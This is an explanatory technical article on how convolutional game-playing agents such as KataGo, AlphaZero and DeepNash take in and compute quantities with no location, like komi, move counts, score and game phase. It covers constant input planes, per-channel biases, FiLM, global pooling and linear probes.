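# How convolutional agents represent time, score and game phase

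## Why quantities without a location are awkward for a convolutional agent

A convolutional agent is a neural network that chooses actions and processes its observation mainly with convolutions over a grid or an image. Researchers have built such agents for tasks including Go, chess, Atari video games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Convolutions suit these tasks because most of the relevant information has a location, such as the point a stone occupies or the tile a wall fills. But good play often also depends on global scalars, which are single numbers that describe the whole situation and have no location, such as the time left, the score, the stage of the game and the chance of winning. For example, a Go player who is ahead should prefer safe moves all over the board, but no single point on the board shows that the player is ahead.

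Understanding such an agent therefore requires knowing where in the network the number is and whether a single direction in the network's activations recovers it. The answers depend on how a convolutional network moves information around.

### From input map to move

A convolutional agent takes a stack of maps as input. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella et al., 2021) describes the usual format for board games as a block of numbers of shape (C, H, W), meaning C channels, each a map with H rows and W columns. In chess, one channel might hold a 1 wherever a white rook stands and a 0 everywhere else. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, feeds its convolutional network 112 channels, each 8×8.

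A convolutional layer turns one stack of channels into another. Each output channel has its own kernel, a small block of weights that usually covers 3×3 squares across all the input channels. The value of output channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$y_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} W_{k,c,u,v}\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v),$$

and a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero, follows. The weights $W$ carry no $i$ or $j$: the layer applies the same kernel at every square. This reuse keeps the number of weights small, as Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, explains, and it means that a pattern learned in one corner works in all four.

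A 3×3 kernel centered on a border cell extends past the edge of the map. Zero padding surrounds the map with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. This also makes the edges detectable.

Deep networks group their layers into residual blocks. A typical block runs two convolutions and adds the result to its own input, so the input passes through unchanged when the convolutions output zero. The chain of blocks, called the trunk, feeds two heads. The policy head scores the possible moves, and the value head, also called the critic, predicts the outcome or the future reward. In the networks of Soemers and colleagues, the policy output is a map that holds the scores for a move at the square where the move happens. Other designs flatten the final maps into one list and give every position its own weights.

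Some agents also have memory. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), which has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs through them three times for every move. Its memory is also a map. Each layer stores 64 numbers for every square of the 10×10 grid, and these carry over from one move to the next.

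### Reach, counting and copies

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the input that can influence it. With 3×3 kernels it grows by one square in every direction per layer, so after $n$ layers it is $(2n+1)\times(2n+1)$. Information therefore needs at least 7 layers to cross an 8×8 board from corner to corner. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) also gives 7 layers for information to travel from h8 to a1. Crossing a 19×19 Go board takes at least 18 layers.

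How severe this is depends on the network. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) introduced KataGo, a Go program whose main training run began with a network of 6 residual blocks and ended with one of 20. The first layer has a 5×5 kernel, which reaches two squares, and each block adds two 3×3 layers, which together reach two more. Convolution alone would therefore carry information 14 squares in the starting network, too few to cross the board, and 42 in the final one, more than enough to cross it.

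With enough depth, information from the far corner can reach every square, but the layers before that point have to work without it. Counting is harder than reaching. If each layer sums pieces with a 3×3 kernel of ones, then after one layer each square holds the number of pieces in its 3×3 neighbourhood. After two layers the sums overlap, so a piece on the square itself counts nine times, while a piece two squares away diagonally counts once. An exact total is possible if two channels shift the pieces left and right by one square per layer while another channel adds up whatever arrives. After 7 layers every square on a chessboard holds the total for its row, and 7 more layers can add the row totals along the columns to give the total for the board. This construction is theoretical, and it uses 14 layers and several channels to compute a simple sum.

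To take a global quantity such as who is winning into account when choosing moves, a purely convolutional network needs a copy of it at every square where it might matter, which is 361 copies of one number on a full-sized Go board. Suppose two positions look identical within $n$ squares of some point but differ further away, so that Black is winning in one and losing in the other. An $n$-layer network without a global shortcut must compute the same activations at that point in both, so if the policy head works square by square, the move there gets the same raw score. Wu observes that strong players in many strategy games favour simple local moves when winning and complications when losing. KataGo has pooling layers, which summarise the whole map in one step, because such conditioning would be "hard or impossible with the limited perceptual radius of convolution alone".

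Chess offers some indirect evidence that having to pass information across the board layer by layer weakens play. Leela's developers moved from convolutions to a transformer, in which every square can use information from every other square within a single layer. They report that their best transformer was 270 Elo points stronger than their best convolutional network when both played without search, with slightly fewer parameters and about 40% less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, found a gain of over 100 Elo in full engine play, where 100 points correspond to an expected score of about 64%. But this is weak evidence about global scalars. The transformers also had position encodings built for chess, and Leela's convolutional design already included Squeeze-and-Excitation layers, which summarise each channel over the whole board. The developers blamed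 missed relations between distant pieces, such as several pieces lined up on one file, and a network can miss those even when the material balance is available at every square.

### Where the numbers come from

Global scalars differ in how they become available to the network, and this decides what the network has to do.

| Source of the number | Examples | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
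| Given from outside | Komi in Go, a game clock | Carry the number to the squares that need it |
| Displayed in the image | The score in an Atari game | Read digits at a fixed place on the screen |
| Computable from the current map | Material in chess, territory in Go | Gather evidence across the board and add it up |
| Recoverable only from history | Elapsed time when no clock is visible | Keep a count in memory |
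| Derived from other quantities | Game phase, chance of winning | Combine several of the above |

Komi, the compensation in points for the player who moves second, can decide who has won but cannot be determined from the board. KataGo takes it as one entry in a list of ten numbers, separate from the maps.

Most other cases depend on how the designers set up the input. In *Checkmating One, by Using Many*, Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues (2024) train a chess network on 52 input planes. Five planes hold the material count and five the material difference, each repeating one value over all 64 squares. The piece planes already determine both quantities. Another plane holds the no-progress count, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which the network could otherwise recover only from history.

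In Sokoban, the DRC receives a 10×10 image with one pixel per tile and no clock, although every step costs 0.1 points of reward and every episode has a time limit. Taufeeque and colleagues drew that limit at random between 91 and 120 steps during training, so even an agent that counted steps perfectly would not know when the episode would end. Time left is therefore a different quantity from time elapsed, and estimating it usually involves some prediction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns robot-control models, defines time left as $1 - t/T$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the length of the whole episode, which is unknown until the episode ends.

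Game phase is the hardest of these quantities to define, because chess players have never agreed on what it is. Fine defines an endgame as a position without queens. Speelman requires each player to have at most thirteen points of material, and Minev allows at most four pieces on the board besides kings and pawns. If each side has two rooks, a knight and five pawns, the position is an endgame by Fine's rule but not by the other two. A position where each side has a queen and four pawns is an endgame for Speelman and Minev but not for Fine.

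The chess site Lichess has a precise rule for identifying the phase of a game, which Helfenstein and colleagues adopt. A position is an endgame if at most six queens, rooks, bishops and knights remain on the board. Otherwise, it is a middlegame if at most ten of them remain, if either player has fewer than four pieces on the back rank, or if a score for how closely the two sides' pieces intermingle exceeds 150. Every other position is an opening. Applying this rule to a single position requires only the current board. But the intermingling score can fall during a game, which could turn a middlegame back into an opening, so when Lichess divides a whole game into phases, it doesn't allow a return to an earlier phase. The phase then also depends on the game's history.

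Helfenstein and colleagues trained separate networks for separate phases and used a fixed rule to choose among them during play. Dividing the game into three phases by the Lichess rule gave stronger play than dividing it into three by move number. Phase clearly matters for choosing moves, since the network trained only on openings had a prediction loss of 3.24 on endgame positions, against 1.26 for the endgame specialist. A single network trained on all phases reached 1.35 without any phase label in its input. This network need not compute the phase internally. Endgames look different locally, with more empty squares around each piece, and kernels that respond to those empty squares could account for much of this performance without any single number for the phase.

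### Reading a number out

Researchers settle such questions with linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The probe computes $\hat{q} = w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the list of activations. Training fits $w$ and $b$ while the network stays fixed. For a continuous quantity, researchers usually measure success with R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0.

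Categories such as game phase need a different baseline. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a measure called recovery, (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. In the chess data of Helfenstein and colleagues, about 40% of the training positions are middlegames, so a phase probe with 70% accuracy would have a recovery of only about 0.5.

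A probe on a map can take three spatial forms. A grid-wise probe reads one square at a time and uses the same weights at each. A pooled probe reads the average of each channel over all squares. A flattened probe reads all squares at once, with separate weights for each. In the DRC, a grid-wise probe on all three layers has 192 inputs, and a flattened probe has 6,400 inputs per layer. A pooled probe is equivalent to a flattened probe with the same weights at every square. A flattened probe can therefore always fit its training data at least as well as a pooled one, but it can also fit far more chance patterns in that data.

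A probe's result can depend on whether it reads pooled or flattened activations. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* found that the Go network Leela Zero stores its estimate of who is winning in checkerboard-like patterns. The positive and negative values in an ideal checkerboard average to almost zero across the board, so a probe on averaged activations could miss a number that a probe on flattened activations reads easily.

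A linear direction is a vector in activation space along which a quantity rises steadily and can be read or changed. The weights of a successful probe are only a candidate for such a direction, because a quantity can be readable without affecting the agent's behaviour. To test a candidate, Taufeeque and colleagues edit the activations. For a probe vector $p$ and activations $h$, they add $p\,(\alpha - p \cdot h)/\lVert p \rVert^2$, the smallest edit that raises the reading $p \cdot h$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, and then check whether the agent acts accordingly.

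A network can also encode a quantity either implicitly or explicitly. Suppose a chess network has an input channel with a 1 on each square that holds a white rook, and White has two rooks. The rook count is implicit, because the number 2 appears nowhere in the channel and can be obtained only by combining many local activations. A grid-wise probe recovers almost nothing, since it gets a 0 on 62 of the 64 squares, as it would on a board with no rooks. A pooled probe gets 2/64 and multiplies by 64, which always gives the correct count. If a later layer writes a 2 at every square, the encoding becomes explicit, because individual activations now contain the number, and the grid-wise probe succeeds as well.

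The pooled probe had a perfect R² on the raw input, before the network had computed anything. The input already had a linear direction for the count, though the count had no location, and the probe did the addition.

Other implicit quantities have no linear direction. Suppose each side has one bishop, and the probe must detect whether the two stand on squares of opposite colours. A flattened linear probe on the piece planes can only add a term for White's bishop, $f$, to a term for Black's, $g$, with the constant absorbed into $f$. The probe should output 0 for light–light and dark–dark, so $f(\text{light})+g(\text{light})+f(\text{dark})+g(\text{dark}) = 0$. It should output 1 for light–dark and dark–light, so the same four terms should sum to 2. No choice of weights satisfies both equations. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the rule. In one case where such a probe improves while the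 linear one gets worse, *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) interprets the result as a sign of an "entangled" encoding. But the more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about what the network has already computed.

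## Supplying a number as a constant plane or a per-channel bias

Designers can give a network a known number directly, commonly as a constant plane, which is an input channel that holds the same value at every position. On an 8×8 board, this stores the number 64 times, but every square has a copy before the first layer runs, so the network doesn't need layers to carry it across the board.

### Constant planes in practice

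AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses 119 input planes for chess, 23 of which are constant. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists fourteen planes for each of the last eight positions. Twelve show the pieces, and two constant planes show how often the position has occurred. The other seven planes, also constant, hold the colour of the player to move, the total move count, four castling rights and the no-progress count, which matters because 50 moves without progress end the game in a draw.

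Shogi needs more constant planes than Go. Captured pieces leave the board and can return anywhere on it, so the number of pieces a player holds has no location. AlphaZero uses a constant plane for each player's count of each of seven piece types, repeated for eight positions. With the planes for repetitions, colour and move count, 138 of the 362 shogi planes are constant. In Go, the only constant plane is the colour, which is enough if komi never changes because the colour then determines who receives it.

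Adding constant planes can help even when the network could work out their contents. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) started from a 39-plane chess input and removed two constant planes, the total move count and the colour. They removed the colour because White often has an advantage, which could distort the evaluation of a position. They kept the no-progress count and added 15 planes, 11 of them constant, including the material counts and material differences that Helfenstein and colleagues also use. The new input gained about 97 ± 30 Elo. Move prediction accuracy hardly changed (58.63% to 58.67%), while the value head's error fell from 0.4448 to 0.4371, so the gain probably came from better evaluation. The constant planes don't account for all of the gain, since the new channels that contributed most to the output were two ordinary maps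 that mark all the pieces of each player.

One of the new planes indicates whether the only two bishops left are on opposite colours. No linear probe on the piece planes can detect this, as the bishop example in the previous section showed, but a linear probe that includes the new plane needs only a single weight to do so.

Constant planes can also serve as clocks. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built DeepNash, an agent for a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Four of its 82 input planes, each 10×10, are constant:

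- the length of the game so far, divided by 2,000, the number of moves after which the game is a draw
- the number of moves since the last attack, divided by 200, which is also a draw limit
- the phase, which is 1 while the players set up their pieces and 0 afterwards
- whether the agent has to choose a piece or a destination for it

Since the limits are fixed, the first two planes give time left as well as time elapsed. A no-attack ratio of 0.9 means the game will end in 20 moves unless someone attacks. The phase is also much simpler than in chess because the rules of Stratego define it.

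DeepNash supplies the no-attack ratio a second time by attaching it to the trunk's 256-channel output before the value head and the two policy heads used to move pieces. For the value head, the ratio is zero during setup. A zero there could therefore mean either that an attack has just happened or that play has not begun, and the value head can distinguish the two only through what the trunk retained of the phase plane.

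An agent can also attach the number to its maps partway through the network. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which a player collects minerals and gas, builds an army and gives orders by clicking on a map. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in their paper *StarCraft II*, tested an agent called FullyConv. It processes the screen and a small overview map with two convolutional layers each, then attaches quantities that have no location, such as the amount of minerals, as constant planes.

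### Why a plane is nearly a bias

In KataGo, Wu supplies komi as an entry in the separate list of ten numbers rather than as a plane. It is divided by 15 and given from the current player's perspective. Five other entries record which of the last five moves were passes, three describe the rules on repetition and suicide, and one gives the parity of komi and board size combined. A linear layer turns the list into one bias per channel, which the network adds at every point of that channel after the first convolution. If the weight from the komi entry to channel $k$ is $V_k$, then a komi of 7.5 adds $0.5\,V_k$ at every point on the board.

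A constant plane does almost the same thing, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the plane holds the value $s$, and a 3×3 kernel connects it to output channel $k$ with weights $W_{k,u,v}$. At any square away from the edge, the plane contributes

$$\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} W_{k,u,v}\, s \;=\; s\,S_k,$$

where $S_k$ is the sum of the nine weights. The contribution is the same at every interior square, so it is a per-channel bias. Across all the channels, it is $s$ times the fixed vector $(S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_K)$. If $S_k = V_k$ for every channel, the plane and the bias are identical in the interior.

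A constant plane and a per-channel bias differ at the edges because of zero padding. On a plane filled with $s$, a 3×3 kernel of ones gives $9s$ inside the board, $6s$ on an edge, where three of its weights fall outside, and $4s$ in a corner, where five do. Other kernels can produce other patterns, since a different row or column of weights falls outside the board at each edge. A kernel whose only nonzero weight is the central one is unaffected by the padding and reproduces a bias exactly.

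A plane can therefore do everything a bias can in the same layer, and can also treat the edges differently. With the kernel of ones, an edge square receives $3s$ less than an interior square. If $s$ is the move count, the network already has a signal that depends on the stage of the game and the distance to the edge.

Each further layer spreads the distortion inward by one square. On an 8×8 board, the part that still behaves like a uniform bias is 6×6 after the first layer, 4×4 after the second, 2×2 after the third and gone after the fourth. On a 19×19 Go board, it is gone after ten layers. The distortion is much larger near the edges than at the center, however. If four layers in a row apply the kernel of ones, with no nonlinearity between them, the four central squares hold $6{,}400s$, about 2.5% less than the $6{,}561s$ they would hold without edges. The corners hold $1{,}225s$, a loss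 of 81%.

A per-channel bias delays the distortion from zero padding by only one layer. KataGo's komi term is uniform when the network adds it, but the next convolution pads the map with zeros again.

The distortion makes some probes less accurate. If a grid-wise probe could read only the channel that the kernel of ones produced, and its weights suited the interior, its estimate would be two thirds of the true number on an edge square and less than half in a corner. A grid-wise probe with more channels might correct for this, because other kernels distort the edges differently. A pooled probe isn't affected, because the average over all squares of the 8×8 board is always $7.5625s$, and dividing by 7.5625 recovers $s$.

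### What the nonlinearity changes

Before the first nonlinearity, the value of channel $k$ at an interior square is $c_k(i,j) + s\,S_k$, where $c_k(i,j)$ is the contribution of the nearby pieces plus the channel's ordinary bias. Raising $s$ by one adds the same vector, with entries $S_k$, to the activations at every interior square in any board position, so $s$ has an exact linear direction at this point.

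Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the channel becomes $\max(0,\; c_k(i,j) + s\,S_k)$. If $S_k$ is positive, the channel stays at zero until $s$ exceeds $-c_k(i,j)/S_k$, then rises linearly. This threshold depends on the pieces nearby, so it differs between squares and between positions. As $s$ grows, channels switch on or off at different values of $s$. The activations move in a straight line between switches and change direction at each one. More convolutions and ReLUs add more bends, but the response to $s$ remains piecewise linear.

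These bends are useful. Without them, the number could only add the same amount everywhere, regardless of what is on the square. Suppose a Stratego network has a channel $d$ that is 1 on squares where an attack is possible and 0 elsewhere, and let $s$ be the no-attack ratio. The next layer can compute

$$\max(0,\; d + s - 1).$$

For $s$ between 0 and 1, the result is $s$ where an attack is possible and 0 elsewhere, so addition followed by a ReLU has multiplied the two quantities. A policy head could use this channel to favour attacks more strongly as the draw approaches. This illustrates what the arithmetic makes possible, and DeepNash may do something quite different.

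Residual blocks can preserve the original direction through many layers. KataGo applies its ReLUs only inside the blocks, so the komi term from the first layer remains unchanged in the sum at the end of the trunk. But every block can add other terms that depend on komi, including ones that cancel the original. The architecture makes it easy to keep a clean linear direction for komi, but finding out whether the trained network has one would require measuring it.

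### Rescaling channels

A bias shifts a channel, and feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) also rescales it. Opanowicz (2021), in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, used FiLM in an agent for StarCraft II. A small network takes the quantities without a location and computes two coefficients for each channel, which act on the whole map:

$$y_c(i,j) = a_c\, x_c(i,j) + b_c.$$

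When FiLM's scale $a_c$ is 1, FiLM just adds an ordinary per-channel bias. When $a_c$ is 0, only the bias remains, and a negative $a_c$ reverses the sign of the map. In Opanowicz's agent, FiLM acts on 8×8 maps inside several residual blocks, and game time is one of the numbers that determine the coefficients.

In the Stratego example, FiLM could set $a_c = s$ and obtain $s \cdot d$ without a threshold. The two methods agree when the pattern is fully present or absent, but differ when it is partly present. For $d = 0.5$, the ReLU version outputs 0 until $s$ exceeds 0.5, whereas FiLM outputs $s/2$ for every $s$. Several ReLU channels with different thresholds could approximate the product, so the main benefit of FiLM is that the network doesn't have to learn this approximation.

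FiLM makes the number harder to find with a probe. When $s$ rises slightly, a rescaled channel changes in proportion to $x_c(i,j)$, which depends on the board. If the channel's pattern appears nowhere, rescaling leaves the channel at zero for every value of $s$, so it adds no information about the number. The term $b_c$ may still carry information that doesn't depend on the board. But a small nonlinear network computes both coefficients, so even $b_c$ need not rise steadily with game time.

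### Adding the number late

Designers can also supply the number after the network has discarded the spatial layout. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied games that continue while the agent plans. They trained a small network, called a gate, to decide how long a separate planner should search before the next move. For Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate processes the board with convolutions and averages the result into 64 features. It encodes the step count as two numbers, passes them through another small network and adds the output to the 64 features.

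Adding a clock after average pooling cannot change how the convolutions treat any particular square. Adding it to every square immediately before pooling would have the same effect, since the average would shift by the same amount. This limitation matters little for the gate, because its only output is one choice about the whole situation. But a policy head that scores moves square by square could not use a number added after pooling unless the network copied it back onto the map.

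Early injection doesn't guarantee local use either. As Vinyals and colleagues describe FullyConv, a 1×1 convolution scores each possible click directly from the combined maps. If $x(i,j)$ stands for the channels from the screen and overview map and $s$ for the broadcast numbers, the score of a click at $(i,j)$ is

$$\ell(i,j) = w \cdot x(i,j) + v \cdot s.$$

The second term is the same at every position. The agent turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides $e^{\ell(i,j)}$ by the sum of $e^{\ell}$ over all positions, so the factor $e^{v \cdot s}$ cancels. The amount of minerals therefore cannot influence where FullyConv clicks, even though every position has a copy of it. It can still influence which type of action the agent chooses, because that output has a layer with a ReLU. Vinyals and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

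Their other memoryless agent, Atari-net, flattens the convolutional maps, joins them with the numbers and passes everything through a layer with a ReLU before choosing the coordinates of a click. Atari-net adds the numbers later than FullyConv does, but they can affect where the agent clicks. DeepNash avoids FullyConv's limitation by applying more convolutions and ReLUs in its policy heads after attaching the no-attack ratio, so the ratio can change which piece the agent prefers to move.

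The two StarCraft agents' scores do not show which approach is better. In a resource-gathering mini-game, the best FullyConv agent averaged 3,978 points and the best Atari-net agent 3,356. In one of the combat mini-games, Atari-net led 81 to 62. The agents also differ in whether they keep the full resolution of the map, which could explain either result. If the calculation above is right, FullyConv's lead in the resource game cannot come from using the mineral count to choose locations.

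### Choosing a scale

The systems in this section scale their inputs in several ways.

| Number | System | Form of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Move count and no-progress count | AlphaZero | One scaled-down value each |
| No-progress count and material | Czech and colleagues | Scaled to between −1 and 1 by the extreme values |
| Komi | KataGo | Divided by 15 |
| Moves since the last attack | DeepNash | Divided by the limit of 200 |
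| Minerals and hit points | Vinyals and colleagues | Logarithm |
| Game time | Opanowicz | Divided by one hour |
| Skill rating of the imitated player | Opanowicz | Divided by 1,000, then one-hot with six entries |

Scaling keeps the numbers comparable with the rest of the input. Piece planes contain zeros and ones, so a raw move count of 80 would contribute 80 times as much as a piece with the same weight. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) mentions that AlphaZero scales down both of its counters. Dividing by a constant changes how far the activations move for each unit, but not the linear direction they move in.

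DeepNash's ratios use the same limits in every game, so each ratio still corresponds to a specific number of moves. If each game had its own time limit and the input were the fraction of time remaining, the input would be 0.5 both with 10 seconds left out of 20 and with 10 minutes left out of 20.

Taking the logarithm of a number makes the input a nonlinear function of it. Vinyals and colleagues do this because quantities such as minerals can become very large. Going from 50 to 100 minerals then changes the input as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This gives the network finer resolution at low values, where a small difference may determine whether the agent can afford another purchase. The first layer has an exact linear direction for the logarithm of the minerals, so a linear probe with only this input would make systematic errors when predicting the amount itself.

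One-hot encoding replaces the number with a list that has one entry per category, with a 1 for the category the number falls in and 0 for the rest. Each category has its own weights, so the network can learn a separate response to each, but two ratings in the same category produce the same input. With six categories, a linear probe on this input can recover the category by giving the entries the weights 1 to 6. However, each step up to the next category changes the input in a different direction, so this is a simple case of a curved encoding.

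Some functions of a number are so irregular that designers supply them separately. The parity of a whole-number komi flips with each additional point. No weight on komi can reproduce this, so KataGo takes parity as a separate input. Wu describes a related parity feature in the score output as "very hard for a neural net to learn on its own".

Normalisation inside the network can undo careful scaling. Opanowicz found it important to give each processed input vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before joining the vectors, probably because their magnitudes still differed. If a linear layer without a constant term turns a positive number $s$ into a vector $s\,v$, doubling $s$ doubles the vector's mean and spread. Normalisation removes both changes, so the result is the same for every $s$. A constant term prevents this total loss because $s$ then affects the vector's direction as well as its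 length.

### Values outside the training range

The Stratego example also shows how a network could fail on an unfamiliar value. The expression $\max(0,\, d + s - 1)$ gives the product of $d$ and $s$ only while $s$ is at most 1. At $s = 1.5$ it gives 1.5 where an attack is possible and 0.5 where none is, so a channel that should mark attacks is active on every square. Training would not have corrected this if it never included values of $s$ above 1. FiLM with $a_c = s$ would still give zero on squares without an attack, but a learned network that computes $a_c$ may also behave badly at unfamiliar values. A one-hot input cannot represent a value beyond its last category.

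A game's rules sometimes prevent an input from exceeding its training range. DeepNash's two ratios cannot exceed 1, because the game ends first. AlphaZero's move count was also capped during training, because Silver and colleagues stopped games that exceeded a maximum length and counted them as draws. A longer game outside training would give the move-count plane a higher value than any the network was trained on.

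Wu reduced the risk by varying komi during training. In 95% of games, KataGo drew komi from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, cut off at three standard deviations, so it lay between 4 and 10. In the other 5%, the standard deviation was 10, to give the network experience with unusual values. Some handicap games and games with odd openings also had an adjusted komi. But the matches Wu used to measure playing strength all had a komi of 7.5, so they provide no evidence about how well KataGo handles extreme values or values it never trained on.

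Besides the three video games, Muppidi and colleagues trained a gate for Speed Go, in which thinking uses up a player's clock. Each training game started with one of twelve clock settings between 100 and 5,700 units. With 300 units, the trained gate strongly favoured the shortest searches, and with 4,100 it chose longer ones much more often. The researchers interpret this as generalisation across budgets. The result is good evidence that the gate uses the clock, but all five settings in the main test were also used in training, so it didn't test whether the gate could extrapolate.

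They also measured the effect of a wrong time input. In the three video games, they set it to zero throughout the episode and left the game and the planner unchanged.

| Game | Normal return | Return with time set to zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,245.6 | 1,571.2 | −30% |
| Tetris | 44.0 | 37.6 | −15% |
| Snake | 15.18 | 15.94 | +5% |

The rise in Snake is probably noise. The same kind of gate scored 16.54 in the main Snake experiment and 15.18 here with all its inputs intact, a gap larger than the rise. In Pac-Man the corresponding gap is about 124 points, far less than the drop of 674. Removing the clock lowered the Pac-Man gate's score more than removing any other input, including its direct view of the board.

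One plausible reason is that the Pac-Man gate normally plans less and reacts faster late in an episode. With the clock stuck at zero, it may have kept planning as if the episode had just begun. In that case, zero was a value familiar from training but wrong for that point in the episode. But if the two-number encoding never produces two zeros during normal play, the input was also outside the training range, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

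## Computing global quantities by pooling over the map

A Go network can receive komi as an input, but it has to estimate who is winning from stones all over the board and make that estimate available wherever it might affect a move. Global pooling combines information from the whole board in one step by reducing each channel to one number, usually its mean or maximum over all positions. A linear layer can then turn these numbers into per-channel biases that apply at every position. KataGo's komi term also reaches every position, but it comes from an input, whereas these biases are computed from the network's own activations.

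### KataGo's pooling block

Wu built this mechanism into two or three of KataGo's residual blocks, spaced at regular intervals through the trunk. In the largest network, which has 256 channels, such a block works as follows:

1. A 3×3 convolution produces 256 channels.
2. The block normalises the first 64 of them and applies a ReLU.
3. It reduces each of the 64 to three numbers: its mean, its mean scaled according to the width of the board, and its maximum.
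4. A linear layer turns these 192 numbers into 192 biases, one for each of the other channels.
5. The block adds each bias at every point of its channel.
6. The biased channels go through a ReLU and another 3×3 convolution, and the block adds the result to its own input.

The linear layer has 36,864 weights, about 6% as many as a 3×3 convolution from 256 channels to 256.

Suppose one pooled channel holds the probability that the player to move will own each point at the end of the game, and another holds the opponent's probability. A single channel for the difference would not work, because the ReLU would remove its negative values. If the two channels' means on a 19×19 board are 0.52 and 0.48, the player leads by 0.04 × 361, or about 14.4 points. The komi term from the first layer can also reach the pooled channels, so the linear layer can subtract 7.5 points if the player is Black, which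 leaves a lead of 6.9.

Suppose another channel is 1 at points where a complicated move is possible and −1 everywhere else. If the linear layer gives it a bias of −0.1 times the lead, the channel after the ReLU is about 0.3 at the complicated points when the player leads by 6.9, and 1.5 when the player is 5 points behind. It stays at zero everywhere else. A single bias therefore changes the preference for complicated moves across the whole board, which is the kind of adjustment to winning or losing that Wu gives as a reason for pooling. The arithmetic shows that the block can produce such behaviour, but nobody has shown that KataGo uses these particular channels.

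In Go, a ko in one corner can also affect how much a threat in the opposite corner is worth. The rules stop a player from immediately retaking a stone in a ko if that would repeat the previous position. The player therefore makes a threat elsewhere first, and if the opponent answers it, the player can retake the stone.

KataGo's policy head contains the same pooling structure. It also has to score passing, a move that has no location. A linear layer computes that score from the pooled values alone.

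Some evidence suggests that networks learn local information suitable for pooling without any training on territory. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes looking at a layer just before global pooling in an earlier, smaller network trained only to predict human moves. The layer contained a pattern that a Go player would recognise as predicted ownership. Wu inspected the layer by eye, which doesn't establish how accurately the pooled values tracked the score.

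Squeeze-and-Excitation blocks, which Hu and colleagues introduced for image classification in 2018, also begin by averaging each channel. A small network then turns the averages into one factor per channel, and the block multiplies each channel by its factor. This resembles FiLM, except that the factors come from the maps themselves. Multiplication can strengthen or weaken a pattern, but unlike adding a bias, it cannot change a channel that is zero everywhere.

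### Mean and maximum

The mean of a channel over the board measures how much of a feature is present, so it suits measuring territory. The maximum shows whether the feature is present at all, which is enough to detect a ko. If a channel is 1 at a single point of a 19×19 board and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 1 but its mean is about 0.003. A second active point doubles the mean and leaves the maximum unchanged.

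The mean and the maximum also respond differently to errors. Suppose each of the 361 points has a 0.1% chance of wrongly being 1, independently of the others. These errors raise the mean by only 0.001 on average, but there is a 30% chance that at least one of them sets the maximum to 1. During training, the mean passes an equal share of the learning signal to every point, while the maximum passes all of it to the point with the highest value.

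Averaging preserves linear combinations. If $A$ and $B$ are two channels, the mean of $A - B$ is the mean of $A$ minus the mean of $B$, so a linear layer can compute it from the pooled values. The maximum lacks this property. On a board with two squares, let $A = (1, 0)$. If $B = (1, 0)$, the maximum of $A - B$ is 0, but if $B = (0, 1)$, it is 1. The separate maxima of $A$ and $B$ are 1 in both cases, so no later layer can compute the maximum of $A - B$ from them alone.

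Neither operation preserves location, so the convolutions before pooling must handle everything that depends on arrangement. For example, a large group of stones is worth nothing if the opponent can capture it, but averaging the raw stone maps would count it at full value.

### Adding up boards of different sizes

A mean has to be multiplied by the area of the board to give a score. The difference of 0.04 in average ownership is worth 14.4 points on a 19×19 board but only 3.2 on a 9×9 board, where Black would lose with a komi of 7.5. KataGo uses the same weights for every board width from 9 to 19, so its value head needs a way to make this conversion.

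For a channel with mean $m$ on a board of width $b$, the value head pools three numbers: $m$, $ml$ and $mq$, where

$$l = \frac{b-14}{10}, \qquad q = \frac{(b-14)^2 - 10}{100}.$$

The 14 is the average of the eleven widths, and the 10 is the average of $(b-14)^2$ over them. Writing $b$ as $14 + (b - 14)$ and squaring gives

$$b^2 = 196 + 28(b-14) + (b-14)^2 = 206 + 280\,l + 100\,q.$$

The sum of the channel over the board is $b^2 m$, so it equals

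$$206\,(m) + 280\,(ml) + 100\,(mq).$$

The same three weights therefore give the exact sum on every board.

| Board width | $l$ | $q$ | $206 + 280l + 100q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.15 | 206 − 140 + 15 = 81 |
| 14 | 0 | −0.10 | 206 + 0 − 10 = 196 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 206 + 140 + 15 = 361 |

Wu could have pooled the sum directly, but it can be hundreds of times larger than the mean. Centring and scaling keep the inputs to the next layer at similar sizes and reduce the overlap between them.

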